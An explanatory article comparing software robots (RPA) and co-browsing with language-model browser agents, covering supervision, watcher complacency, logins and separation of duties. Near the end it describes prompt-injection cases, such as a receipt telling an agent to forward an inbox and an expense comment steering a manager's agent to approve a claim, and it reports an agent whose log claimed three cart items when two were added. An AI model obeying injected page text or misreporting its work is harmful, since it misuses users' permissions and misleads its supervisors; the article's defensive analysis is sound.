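# Attended software robots and co-browsing as precedents for supervising browser agents

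## What attended robots, unattended robots and co-browsing are

A software robot is a program that follows a written script to click, type and read in other programs' screens. Offices use them for work that a clerk would otherwise do by hand, such as copying orders out of emails into an accounting system. The business practice of building and running these robots is called robotic process automation (RPA), and people in the industry call the robots "bots". Some run on an employee's computer while the employee sits there, and others run on a separate machine with nobody in front of it.

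In co-browsing, customer support staff look at web pages together with a customer, and sometimes click and type for them, using software that keeps their two browsers synchronized. Support staff have done this since the late 1990s.

A browser agent is a newer kind of system in which a language model (the type of program behind chatbots) decides, step by step, what to click and type in a browser. Someone has to decide whether a person watches the agent, whose login it uses, when it must stop and ask, and what record it leaves. Companies that use software robots and support desks that use co-browsing have had to make much the same decisions.

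### How a software robot works

A software robot operates a program through the same screens people use, so nobody has to alter the program or build a connection to it. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (Laakmann, Ciftci and Janiesch, 2025), a review of 45 publications, calls this working "outside-in". The typical job is known as a swivel-chair process, in which someone takes structured data out of one application, applies a few rules, and types the result into another.

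A developer can draw the script as a flowchart, or a recorder can capture every click and keystroke while a person does the task and then translate the recording into a script. Vu, Leopold and van der Aa (2025), in *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?*, examined the websites of 18 leading vendors and found that about 55 percent offered such a recorder and around 20 percent offered tools that turn a written description of a process into a robot. Laakmann and colleagues point out that people tend to record the task when everything goes well, so the awkward cases never get into the script. An exception is a case that the script cannot finish because the data break a rule or a program malfunctions.

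The robot also has to find the right button. Older "screen scrapers" replayed exact mouse movements, which fails if a window opens in a different place. Current tools use selectors. According to *About Selectors* by UiPath, one of the largest RPA vendors, a selector is a short piece of structured text that lists the attributes of the target and of everything that contains it, from the application's top window down. For the Submit button on an expenses page, it might give the name of the browser, then the title of the page, then an element with the tag "button" and the name "Submit". When the script reaches that step, the robot searches the screen for a match.

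This works only while the attributes keep their values. If an application gives the button a new identifier every time it starts, a selector that relies on the identifier will not find it, so robots need upkeep whenever screens change.

A script can branch, for example by sending amounts over some limit down one path and smaller amounts down another, but a person wrote both paths. Machine learning has changed this less than vendors' advertising suggests. In eight of the nine reports from practice that Laakmann and colleagues reviewed, the robots used machine learning while running, mostly to extract data from documents such as scanned invoices. In such robots, a model may read the total on an invoice, but rules still determine what the robot does with that total.

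Companies with more than a few robots usually run them from an orchestrator, a central server that starts, schedules and logs robots and holds their credentials. UiPath sells one called Orchestrator. UiPath's *Introduction* to the product describes it as a web application for managing robots, the resources they use, and which people have access to what. According to an older edition of the documentation, it delivers the correct version of each script to each robot, shares out queued work among them, tracks robots and users' permissions, and stores the logs.

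### Attended and unattended robots

An attended robot runs while the person who started it is present, usually on that person's computer and under their login. An unattended robot starts on a schedule or in response to an event, and runs on a separate machine with nobody watching.

UiPath uses an expense report as an example in its guidance on choosing between attended and unattended robots. An employee starts the robot and supplies her own login to the expenses system. The robot fills in the form, attaches the required documents, and submits it. She is there the whole time and can pause or stop it. UiPath says the employee must use her own login, and an attended robot must never have permissions its user lacks.

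UiPath recommends an unattended robot for its companion example, approving expense reports. No employee is present. The robot logs in to the approval system with credentials that an administrator has set up, goes through the submitted reports, and approves any that meet a rule, such as a total below a certain amount.

According to UiPath's *Robot Admin Guide*, users launch attended robots from a desktop program called UiPath Assistant or through certain events on their own workstation, while unattended robots usually run on separate machines and receive their jobs from the orchestrator. Vu and colleagues give the examples of an unattended robot that sends out management reports every day at nine and one that archives an invoice as soon as another system signals that the company has paid it.

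Microsoft makes nearly the same distinction in its competing product, Power Automate. According to Microsoft's *Run desktop flows*, a signed-in user starts an attended run on demand and steps in if it needs a decision. According to *Run unattended desktop flows*, an unattended run requires a machine with no user signed in. Power Automate opens a new Windows session with stored credentials, runs the script, and signs the session off. If somebody logs in to the machine partway through, the run may fail, so a manager cannot safely log in to check on it.

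An unattended run can still involve a person. Microsoft's *Attended and unattended scenarios* makes an exception for processes that include an approval, and treats the approver as a third party to the automation. Definitions also vary a little. Vu and colleagues classify robots mainly by who invokes them, and allow that an attended one may run on a dedicated server, whereas UiPath classifies them by whether a human is there to supervise. In the review by Laakmann and colleagues, 12 publications describe attended arrangements, 10 unattended and 4 hybrid, and none of the hybrid descriptions comes from a report of actual use. All 18 vendors surveyed by Vu and colleagues sell both types, but this is limited evidence of demand because the list came from a market analysis whose criteria favoured such vendors.

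### Co-browsing, screen sharing and remote control

In co-browsing, two people view the same web page at once, and the second can point at things or, if the first allows it, act in the page. In customer support the second person is a support worker, or representative. (Contact centres say "agent", a word that now invites confusion with software.)

*RCB*, a paper by Yue, Chu and Wang on their own co-browsing system, places co-browsing between two cruder techniques. One is sending someone a link, which fails for most pages behind a login and for pages like online maps, where the same address can show different contents to each viewer. The other is using software that shares a whole screen or application and, for joint work, gives the remote person control of it. That requires a lot of trust from a customer who only wants help with one form.

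Plain screen sharing lets another person watch a moving picture of the screen. Remote desktop control also lets that person use their own mouse and keyboard to control the whole computer, including mail and files. Co-browsing is limited to the web page. Zoom, which sells a co-browsing kit, says that co-browsing differs from screen sharing because it stays inside the browser, gives no control of the wider system, and lets a company hide sensitive data. Hiding chosen page contents from the other party is called field masking. Zoom's list is sales material, but most of these differences do follow from how co-browsing works.

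*Building a Collaborative Web Environment for Supporting End Users* (Aoki, 2002) describes a system from IBM's Tokyo laboratory that works this way. A relay server between the two browsers and the website inserts a small program into every page that passes through. When the customer types "Japan" into a form, the program sends the field's identifier and new value to the same program in the representative's browser, which fills in the same field there, so no image of the screen has to be sent. Both browsers then hold the same completed form, and if both submitted it, the customer would end up with two orders. To prevent this, the system designates one browser as the lead, forwards only its requests to the website, and passes the reply back to both.

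Because co-browsing software handles individual clicks and entries, it can allow some and block others. 8x8, a contact-centre supplier, has one mode in which the representative can only watch and highlight, another that also allows moving between pages, and a default mode that gives full control, including filling in forms. Oracle's *Cobrowse with a Customer* likewise tells representatives that they are in effect taking control of the customer's browser.

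### From shared browsers to contact centres

Co-browsing is almost as old as the popular web. Mosaic, the first widely used browser, had a "Collaborate" option in its Windows version that let one user host a session and control what the others saw. In *Netskills Corner*, Kelly describes a session on 14 February 1996 in which he led five colleagues through pages about the future of the web. Each could choose whether to follow other people's clicks and whether to broadcast their own. One of them, Simon Dobson, liked being able to follow a side link on his own and come back, but complained that chat messages could arrive out of order. GroupLab, a Canadian research group, built a shared browser called GroupWeb, and its *Publications of 1996* lists two papers on it. According to GroupLab's *GroupWeb* page, a link that one person followed opened on everyone's screen, and each participant had a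 pointer that the others could see.

These were tools for meetings and teaching, and customer service uses soon followed. Kobayashi, Shinozaki and colleagues (1998) presented *Collaborative Customer Services Using Synchronous Web Browser Sharing* at an academic conference on cooperative work. In September 1999, the network-equipment maker Cisco agreed to buy WebLine for $325 million in stock. Cisco (1999) said WebLine's software synchronised the pages of a customer and a representative.

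The clothing retailer Lands' End was an early and visible user of co-browsing. It opened a service called Lands' End Live in September 1999 according to Orr's *A Dash of the Web for Good Measure*, or in October according to destinationCRM's *One on One with your Personal Shopper*. A shopper clicked a link, got a phone call, and then looked at the same pages as the representative while they talked. A sister service let two friends shop together, but only the friend who had set up the session could buy anything, according to Chief Marketer's *Adding the Human Factor*. The same article quotes the company's head of e-commerce, who could not say how much the services had added to sales because online sales were growing so fast anyway. Cisco (2000) named a New York health insurer and a bank among the first companies to use a contact-centre package that combined phone calls with shared pages and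 forms.

### Browser agents

With a browser agent, the user states a goal in ordinary words, for instance "file my expenses for the Lisbon trip". The software then goes round a loop:

1. It captures the current page, as a screenshot or as text with a list of the buttons and fields.
2. It passes this to the language model, along with the goal and usually a history of the actions so far.
3. The model outputs the next action, such as clicking "New report" or typing 84.50 into the amount field.
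4. The software carries out that action in the browser, the page changes, and the loop starts again.

The loop ends when the model outputs that the task is complete, the software reaches a step or time limit, or a person stops it.

A browser agent works without a script written in advance. If the company moves its Submit button, the selector a robot uses to find the button may match nothing, which stops the run, while an agent will often find the button in its new place. But the same flexibility means the agent might attach the wrong receipt or press Delete, and a reviewer can't catch these mistakes beforehand by reading a script.

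Prompt injection is text in a page or file that a language model wrongly treats as instructions. A hotel receipt could contain an instruction to forward the traveller's inbox to a stranger, and an agent that opened the receipt to find the total might try to follow it. A scripted robot can copy a wrong number from the same receipt, but the receipt's text cannot add a step to its script.

A supervisor is the person who watches, approves or reviews what a robot or browser agent does. In the expenses case, that would probably be the employee herself. She might have the agent wait for her approval before it submits, which is called a checkpoint. If it gets a date wrong, she can take the mouse and keyboard, fix it and hand control back, which is called a takeover. Afterwards she could review the run in a session replay, the stored sequence of screenshots and actions.

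| Arrangement | Who acts | Who watches | Who can stop it | Does anyone know the steps beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended robot | The robot, usually under the user's login | The user, who is present | The user | Yes: a person wrote or recorded them |
| Unattended robot | The robot, with stored credentials | Nobody at the machine; staff can check status and logs through the orchestrator | An operator, through the orchestrator | Yes: a person wrote or recorded them |
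| Co-browsing | The customer and, with permission, the representative | Each sees what the other does in the page | Either one, by ending the session | No: the two people work them out as they go |
| Browser agent | The software, on the language model's choices | The user, a colleague or nobody, depending on the product and the user's habits | The user or operator, if they notice in time | No: only the goal |

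A browser agent is like a software robot in that a program does the clicking, and like co-browsing in that nobody has fixed the clicks in advance. Neither older practice has had to deal with both at once. Some of what companies learned from robots surely depends on the steps being scripted. For example, it makes sense to test a run thoroughly and then stop watching if the next run will take the same steps. Other lessons, such as limiting a program's login to what its task needs, seem to apply to anything that clicks. For each supervision task, the question is which older lessons depend on fixed steps.

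## Deciding whether a person stays with the run

For each process it automates, a company has to decide whether somebody will sit with the robot while it works, and usually nobody does. In TechTarget's *Attended vs. unattended RPA bots*, Carl Lehmann, an analyst at 451 Research, says that the vast majority of robots are unattended. He gives no count to support this impression, but the criteria RPA teams use do lead them toward unattended robots for most office work.

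### The usual criteria

UiPath recommends attended robots for small, fragmented tasks, and unattended ones for complex, highly repetitive batch work where decisions follow fixed rules. A fragmented task is one that comes up in the middle of a person's other work. TechTarget gives the example of a call-centre worker who starts a robot on answering the phone. The robot collects the caller's details from several applications while the worker, who has to be there anyway, talks to the caller.

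The length of a run matters because an attended robot usually takes over the user's mouse, keyboard and screen. People can put up with that for half a minute, but a three-hour run would keep them off their computer all morning.

Some tasks also need something only the person knows. Gina Schaefer of the consulting firm Deloitte says in the same article that people keep the steps only they can do, because the rules are too complex or lack a pattern. The robot does the fixed steps in between. So the user of an attended robot is often at the desk to do part of the work, and any watching is secondary.

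High volume favors unattended robots. A bank that wants to raise cash-machine limits on every account before a hurricane, another of TechTarget's examples, will not want an employee to start a robot for each customer.

Work that needs more permissions than the employee has should also go to an unattended robot, which she can't interrupt. UiPath warns that nothing isolates a running robot from the person at the machine. If a company let one attended robot both submit and approve expense reports, an employee could pause it just after it had logged in to the approval system, and then approve any report she liked.

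UiPath does not list the cost of an error as a separate criterion, though in its example the unattended robot approves only reports under a set amount. A bank's experience gives a better idea of how companies handle costly errors. For *What Do You See in Your Bot?*, Oshri and Plugge (2021) interviewed 15 people at KAS Bank, a Dutch bank that provides custody and fund administration to institutional investors. The bank had begun using robots in 2016 and had five running 20 financial processes. It chose processes that were transactional, routine, repetitive and simple, then scored them on feasibility and on their effects on service quality and customers.

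Some of these robots produced reports for outside clients, where a mistake would be awkward at the very least. The bank had operations staff check for errors after the run rather than during it, by reading the finished reports before they went out.

### Splitting one job between two robots

Some jobs need a person's knowledge and also take hours, so they fit neither type of robot. The common remedy is to split them between the two. An attended robot asks the person for the input and puts it in a queue, a list of work items waiting for a robot. An unattended robot on another machine then takes the item and does the long part.

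A developer who posts on UiPath's user forum as hacky, in *Ui based automation, attended robot, i want it to run in background*, had run into the problem that this pattern solves. The developer had built an attended robot for a client's laptop. The client started it, filled in five input boxes, and then had to leave the machine alone for two to three hours. Another forum member replied that this was the wrong way to run the process and proposed five steps:

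1. The user starts an attended robot.
2. The robot asks for all the input it needs.
3. It puts the answers in a queue and triggers an unattended robot.
4. The attended robot finishes and the user gets the computer back, while the unattended robot works for two to three hours.
5. The unattended robot notifies the user when it is done, perhaps by email.

hacky could not do this, because the client had no unattended robot. The client was already running the job outside working hours, and the developer feared that runs might grow to six or seven hours. Other members discussed a feature called picture-in-picture, which gives the robot a second session on the same computer so that the user can carry on working in the first. It was experimental at the time, and one member had found that the same browser would not open in both sessions. The developer seems to have left without a solution. It is one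 anecdote from one forum, but it does show that the pattern depends on a company having a second machine and a robot to put on it.

The split works because the script determines what information the robot will need, so the developer could identify all five questions before the first run. A developer can't do this for a browser agent, because nobody knows beforehand which pages it will visit or what choices it will face there.

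Some agents ask the user to approve a plan first, which is a little like the first half of the split. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, Magentic-UI, on people who had not used it before. Its users can edit the plan before the agent acts. But participants' idea of a correct result often changed as they worked with the agent, and some revised the plan after seeing the "final" answer. A queue would have fixed their request too early. The split should carry over well to an expense claim, where the form determines what the agent must be told, but probably badly to a request like "find us a hotel near the conference", where people discover their preferences by looking at hotels.

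### What it would cost to watch

An experiment on a medical portal can be used to estimate how long a person would have to watch a run. A Brazilian breast specialist had been looking up her patients on a laboratory's website and downloading their mammography and ultrasound reports by hand. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) automated this task in two ways, with a script and with a browser agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, cheap model from Google. Both versions processed the same 69 patients and repeated the whole job a week later.

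| | Scripted robot | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on whether to download a document | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Reports missed, both rounds together | 0 of 142 | 5 of 142 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents downloaded, both rounds together | 5 | 11 |
| Average time per patient | 16.07 seconds | 207.21 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The accuracy figures cover 456 decisions for each version, and in most of them the correct decision was to leave a document alone. The script got 5 wrong and the agent got 16 wrong.

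Schulz and colleagues gave the agent the same fixed code that the script used for filtering exams by date and keyword, and a fixed tool for saving the reports, so the model decided less than it would in an ordinary browser agent. An agent with more freedom might have done worse, and a stronger model might have done better. The portal's layout also stayed the same throughout, which suits a script. They acknowledge that they could not test whether the agent would have coped better with a redesign, which is the main reason to choose an agent.

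At these speeds, 69 patients take about 18 minutes by script and almost 4 hours by agent. At $20 an hour, having someone watch the whole agent run would cost about $80, while the agent's own costs for the 71 reports in a round come to about $13. The researchers divided the total time of all executions by the number of patients, and it is unclear whether that total covers one round or both. If it covers both, a round takes half as long, but the agent is still 13 times slower than the script.

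The agent took almost three and a half minutes per patient, and there was roughly one report for each. Schulz and colleagues did not time the doctor's manual downloads, but she is unlikely to have needed much longer. Watching the whole run would therefore probably have saved little or no time over doing the job by hand.

An earlier comparison found the same gap in speed, though it was smaller on simple work. In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) compared UiPath's software with Anthropic's Computer Use, a tool that lets a language model operate a computer, on three exercises from a practice site for RPA developers. They ran each exercise ten times with each tool, except for one exercise that the agent could not complete.

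The easiest task was to watch a fictional share price and report when it fell below $70. The script took 53.9 seconds on average and always succeeded, while the agent took 109.8 seconds and succeeded nine times. The second task was to copy details from four invoices into a file. The script took 20 seconds and never failed, while the agent took 202.8 seconds and succeeded six times out of ten. The third task was to fill in a form whose fields moved after every entry. The script completed it every time. The agent found the right fields but then froze, and the researchers stopped after one attempt.

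These success rates are weak evidence about current agents. With only ten runs each, the difference on the invoices is not statistically significant (p = 0.087), and the tool was a beta version running on a model from May 2025. The figures on preparation time may stay relevant for longer. The researchers took about four hours to build the invoice script and about 15 minutes to write the agent's instructions, although the four hours include an hour the developer spent learning to extract text from images and another hour fixing a mistake.

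This suggests comparing the time spent watching with the preparation time the agent saves. The agent saved 225 minutes of preparation on the invoices, and watching every run for 202.8 seconds would use up that saving after about 67 runs. In the share-price exercise, the agent saved only 28 minutes, which watching would use up after about 15 runs. So a watched agent can make sense for a task done a few times a year, but a daily job would lose the benefit within weeks or months. The calculation leaves out repairs to the script when screens change, and including them would move the break-even point later.

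### Whether watchers notice mistakes

All of this assumes that a watcher would catch the errors, but research on pilots and other operators gives reasons to doubt it. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people monitor an automatic system less closely than they should, typically because it has been working well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it.

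*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports one of the experiments behind this conclusion. Non-pilots in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for engine malfunctions and sometimes missed them. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse at spotting its failures than those with the varying one. When people had only the engines to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, whether the system's reliability was constant or varied.

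People can monitor automation if they do nothing else and know how to recognise the failure. But attended robots are meant for people who are doing something else. A call-centre worker talks to a customer while the robot fetches the customer's records, which is almost exactly the arrangement that produced complacency in the simulator. People's monitoring also slipped most when the automation was steadily reliable, as a well-tested script is.

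No controlled study appears to have measured how often users of attended robots catch the robots' mistakes. The RPA industry's belief that a person at the desk makes a run safer rests on common sense and the person's ability to press stop.

Oshri and Plugge point out that people can see a factory robot move, so they can anticipate what it will do and adjust, but people working beside a software robot have very few such cues. At KAS Bank, employees at first did not understand what the robots were or how a program could do their jobs. After the robots arrived, they lost track of who was doing what.

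Before automation, each employee knew a few steps of a process well, and the bank's development team had trouble finding anyone who could describe a process from start to finish. When a robot could not complete a case, an employee had to correct the data but could no longer see where it came from. Some employees found this discouraging and looked for other work.

The study covers a single bank, and the interviewees included managers, process designers and a programmer, so some of what the paper reports about ordinary employees is second-hand. Nobody measured how many errors the staff missed. Even so, the study also raises a problem for live watching, because someone who has only ever known three steps of a process will not be very good at watching a robot do all twelve.

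### Watching an agent whose steps vary

The argument for watching browser agents live is that an agent, unlike a tested script, may take different steps next time. A script can still go wrong unnoticed if a screen changes. In a position paper, *Toward a Human-Centered Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that agents work out how to handle data as they go, with no human review. They see the user's ability to follow each step and intervene as an advantage of GUI agents.

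The two experiments support the premise. In the medical portal, the agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, with the same patients and website. Schulz and colleagues could not explain the difference. They did find that the script's wrong downloads happened because it sometimes picked the wrong part of the page, or one that was still loading. After they corrected the rule, the fault did not come back. In the invoice exercise, Průcha and colleagues found that the agent sometimes opened an office program it did not need, which usually ruined the run.

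Testing an agent once and then leaving it unattended is riskier than doing the same with a script. If the researchers had run only the portal's second round, they would have seen an agent that missed nothing.

The same variation makes an agent harder to watch, so it doesn't follow that live watching is the answer. Someone who has seen a script run fifty times knows what comes next and will probably notice if a strange window opens. With an agent, an unexpected page may be a mistake or just another way to complete the task. Chen and colleagues concede that this kind of automation can make unintended actions harder to detect and correct, though they have no data from users.

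The agent's errors at the portal would have been particularly hard for a watcher to see. When the agent missed a report, the watcher would just have seen it finish with one patient and move on to the next. To catch a wrong document, the watcher would have had to read it, because the portal's labels were inconsistent and sometimes blank, and letters about upcoming operations had names much like those of the reports.

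Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve employees of a large technology company to use Magentic-UI, a browser agent, for three tasks at the same time. Each participant had a live view of the browser and could take it over at any point. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts at adding a pizza to an online cart, five of ten at collecting tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and ten of twelve at working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

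In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent had not scrolled down to the relevant section, although the section's heading was visible. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but only two had been added in the browser.

Nobody ran the same agent without a supervisor, so it is unclear from these figures how many mistakes the participants caught. The researchers deliberately divided people's attention by giving them three tasks at once. This was realistic, because eight of the twelve said they would want to leave such a system running and come back later, mostly because it was slow. One of them said that if he didn't check straight away, it was hard to go back.

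The same team later asked people to judge finished runs, and those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably. This points to a weakness of watching an agent, since people may take sensible-looking steps as evidence for the result. In the team's last study, also with twelve people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not make their judgments meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display.

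The best evidence for having a person watch the run comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025). *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested agents on 16 kinds of manipulative website design, such as pre-ticked boxes and misleading consent questions. Agents often failed to recognise the trick, and some recognised it but carried on to finish the task. One agent that was supposed to subscribe to a content creator also agreed to personalised advertising, because it took the consent to be compulsory.

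Tang and colleagues then had people supervise the best-performing agent in a "watch mode", where they could observe its actions and approve or block them. With a supervisor, the agent avoided more of the tricks, but some still worked. Supervisors' attention also narrowed to part of the screen, and the work was mentally tiring.

That benefit is real, and it probably extends to other cases where the danger is visible on the page and the person knows what it looks like. But the participants were in an experiment, watching one agent at a time. Watching an agent work in a laboratory portal for four hours would be a much harder test, and nobody seems to have run it.

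The flight-simulator result complicates this a little, since people monitored better when the system's reliability varied. An agent's occasional odd behaviour may not keep its supervisor alert in the same way, because the supervisor has to work out whether a step is a fault at all, while the participants in that experiment already knew what an engine fault looked like.

A manager also can't easily check whether the supervisor is paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a programming agent, warns that a long back-and-forth with an agent may consist of reflexive requests for corrections. The researchers tracked people's gaze and bodily signals as well as their clicks to find out whether they were scrutinising the work. They also included failures that gave no visible sign, to see whether anyone would start checking unprompted. Few employers will do this, and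 a record that someone had the live view open all afternoon would not show whether they were watching it.

Watching also competes with other kinds of oversight for the same person's time. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it in real time, and reviewed the result afterwards. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This shortcut at least doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but most tasks on web pages have no ready-made test.

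Some do have a cheap substitute for a watcher, as in the portal experiment. Because the agent's omissions changed from one round to the next, comparing the two sets of downloads would have exposed all five missing reports. A second run costs about $13, compared with $80 for a watcher. Running a script twice would not help in the same way, because a faulty rule would usually produce the same fault again.

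Comparing two runs won't catch a mistake that the agent makes both times, and it only suits tasks that leave the website unchanged, since repeating a payment could pay the same invoice twice. For payments, orders and other actions that are hard to undo, a person has to see the action before it happens. A moment of someone's attention is easier to get than four hours of it, although people may hurry their approvals too.

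## Choosing whose account and permissions the run uses

A run can only do what its login permits, so the choice of account limits the damage from anything the supervisor misses. A robot can use the login of the person who starts it or have its own.

UiPath's rule is that an attended robot uses its user's own login and never has permissions the user lacks. In its current documentation, UiPath says attended robots should run under ordinary user accounts because they act in the place of real people. The type of robot it recommends for attended work runs under the account of whoever starts it, with exactly that person's rights.

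The rule mostly protects the company from the user, who could otherwise get hold of the robot's rights.

### The expense report, step by step

UiPath says the rule exists because the robot is not isolated from the person at the machine, who can pause it and click in its windows.

Suppose a company builds one attended robot for the whole expense process. To save the finance department some work, the developer has it approve small claims too, using a finance login stored with the robot. An employee could then do the following:

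1. She starts the robot and enters her own password for the expenses system.
2. The robot fills in a claim for a $60 taxi fare, attaches the receipt and submits it.
3. The robot opens the approval system and signs in with the finance login.
4. She pauses the robot. The approval system is now open on her screen, signed in as finance.
5. She finds a $4,000 claim that she filed last week and clicks "Approve".
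6. She lets the robot continue. It approves the taxi fare and signs out.

She never learned the finance password, so hiding it from her would not have helped. UiPath gives this as an illustration and doesn't claim that anyone has done it, but doing it would take no technical skill.

The remedy is to end the attended robot's job at step 2 and leave approval to an unattended robot, whose session no employee can take over. That robot needs a fixed rule because nobody is there to use judgment. If the rule is to approve claims under $200 and leave the rest for a manager, one wrong approval costs less than $200. An employee who knows the limit could still split a $900 dinner into five claims of $180, so someone should check the totals occasionally.

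Under the principle accountants call separation of duties, a company divides a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it alone. For example, one person claims money and another approves the claim. A robot that does both jobs can undo this separation without anybody's official role changing.

The same gap can reopen when an unattended robot breaks. UiPath notes that someone may log in to the robot's machine to look for faults, and may run the robot there in attended mode, even in live use. That person then has the approval system open, as the employee did. The US General Services Administration's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021, revised April 2025) partly addresses this by calling for each robot to have a custodian, who manages it day to day and whose own access is comparable to the robot's. A custodian who is already allowed to approve expenses gains no extra access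 by pausing the robot, but the company still has to stop her from approving her own expenses.

### Robot accounts and password vaults

UiPath calls an unattended robot's own login a robot account. UiPath compares it to a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and recommends robot accounts for processes that no particular user should be responsible for.

Under GSA's *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023), the agency's unattended robots have their own accounts with only the access they need. Several automations may share an account if they need the same permissions. An automation that needs more than a standard user's permissions must have a separate account, which normally serves one process. If one account were used for both submitting and approving expenses, a robot could file a claim and then approve it, which no employee could do.

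GSA's reviewers can find out which permissions a robot needs because it follows a script and takes the same steps on each run. The project team records a narrated video of the automation and extracts the workflow. For more complex robots that have their own account, the reviewers use the video and workflow to check and correct the list of permissions. Nobody can produce such a list for a browser agent with the same confidence, because its next task may take it to different pages.

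The arrangement of accounts in the orchestrator can also undo the separation. In UiPath's product, an account that an administrator adds to a folder gets the same access to every folder beneath it, and nobody can remove that access lower down. Unless someone picks an account by hand, the orchestrator may start a job under any account in the job's folder. If an administrator puts the submitting and approving accounts in one folder, either account could therefore end up running either job.

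A website can store passwords in a scrambled form that nobody can reverse, because it only has to check whether a password matches, but a robot has to type the real one. Alexiou (2020), an IT auditor, warns in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation* that if people store the password in the robot, in plain text or in a form that software can decrypt, anyone with access to the robot can usually retrieve it. Alexiou adds that older kinds of automation had the same weakness.

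Companies deal with this by using a credential vault, a protected store that supplies the password when the robot needs it. The developer writes only a reference such as "approval login" into the script, and an administrator enters the actual password. UiPath says the system also records who obtains and manages the credentials. UiPath supports several vault products, including CyberArk and Microsoft's Azure Key Vault. Vaults make it easier to change passwords often. According to Microsoft, Power Automate can pick up a changed password when a run starts, so nobody has to update the connection by hand.

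The vault mainly protects unattended robots. GSA's attended robots use the custodian's own password, which Windows keeps in a store that any program running as that user can read. But GSA runs these robots on virtual desktops, which staff use over the network, and does not let robots run on staff workstations.

### What a robot account costs

Running the robot under the employee's login is cheap because somebody already manages that account, whereas a robot account needs licences, machines and upkeep.

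UiPath licenses unattended robots by the runtime, which allows one job to run at a time. In its example, a company that assigns ten runtimes to each of four connected machines needs 40 licences, even if only 25 jobs are running. Microsoft also requires a particular paid plan for unattended runs. In UiPath, jobs that work through the screen generally need a machine each, so starting 15 at once requires 15 available machines. UiPath advises creating every robot account on every machine where it might run, so three accounts and two machines mean six sets of login details to keep matching.

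Logging in can be harder for a robot than for a person because many systems now require multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone. Oracle's *Security for Robots* recommends giving the robot a service account and turning multifactor authentication off for it. The robot can then log in, but if the account can approve payments, anyone who steals its password can approve them too. GSA's playbook instead requires multifactor authentication for any robot whose mistakes could do at least moderate harm, although agencies may adapt the playbook to their needs.

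Two sign-in methods can satisfy both concerns. According to UiPath's *Using EntraID users with multifactor authentication (MFA) for unattended robots*, a robot can sign in with a virtual smart card. But this does not work on servers that run several robots at once, so the company needs more machines. Microsoft has introduced login by digital certificate, which it says meets multifactor requirements for both attended and unattended runs.

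An organization also has to remove people's access when it retires a robot. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), GSA had retired 24 robots with a total of 56 custodians. It missed its policy's 14-day deadline for removing access for 55 of them. Seven custodians of a robot that handled personal data such as social security numbers kept their access for almost ten months. GSA had not removed the developers' access to any of the retired robots.

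The auditors also read the security plans for 16 systems that robots used. Ten of the plans did not list and authorize the robot accounts, and seven did not mention robots. When GSA learned of the gaps, it changed its requirement to update the plans to a suggestion. Its chief financial officer and chief information officer later agreed with the auditors' recommendations but did not fully agree with the finding.

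These figures show how long people kept access they no longer needed, not that anyone misused it. But GSA had a written policy, a security team and only 143 robots, including retired ones. A company that rushes to give accounts to browser agents will probably do worse.

### When the program can take instructions from a page

In the expense example, a person uses the robot's rights. A browser agent makes the reverse possible. If it holds a person's logins and reads a page containing a prompt injection, whoever wrote that page may be able to use that person's rights. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its legitimate rights on behalf of a person who lacks them.

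UiPath's rule doesn't prevent this. An attended robot may do anything its user may do, but in practice its script takes it only to the expenses site, where it fills in one form and presses one button. An agent without a script is limited only by the employee's permissions. Signed in as her, it could also read her mail, change her bank details in the payroll system, or message her colleagues.

Microsoft warns users of its computer-using agents that screenshots, web pages and other inputs may contain hidden instructions meant to influence what the agents do. It advises running the agents in trusted, isolated environments. GSA is more cautious and allows machine learning in its robots only by exception, with additional approval from two security officials.

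Tight permissions help even if the model follows an injected instruction. An agent signed in only to the expenses system can't follow the hotel receipt's instruction to forward the traveller's inbox, because it has no access to that inbox. It might still file a false claim with its expenses login, but that is a smaller problem and easier to correct. Limiting a login to its task therefore matters more for browser agents than it did for robots. It also doesn't depend on a supervisor noticing anything.

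Separation of duties is harder to keep with a browser agent than with a software robot. Suppose a manager asks an agent to go through her team's expense reports and approve the reasonable ones. An employee could write in his report's comment field that finance has already cleared the claim and that there is no need to open the receipts. UiPath's unattended robot compares an amount with a limit, so no comment changes the result. The manager's agent reads the comment along with the rest of the page and may act on it. If it does, the employee will have approved his own claim with the manager's login.

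A company could let a model read the receipts but still use a fixed rule to decide which claims to pay. Many robots that use machine learning already process invoices this way. A misleading receipt could still cause the model to get the total wrong, but the rule would cap the loss on each claim.

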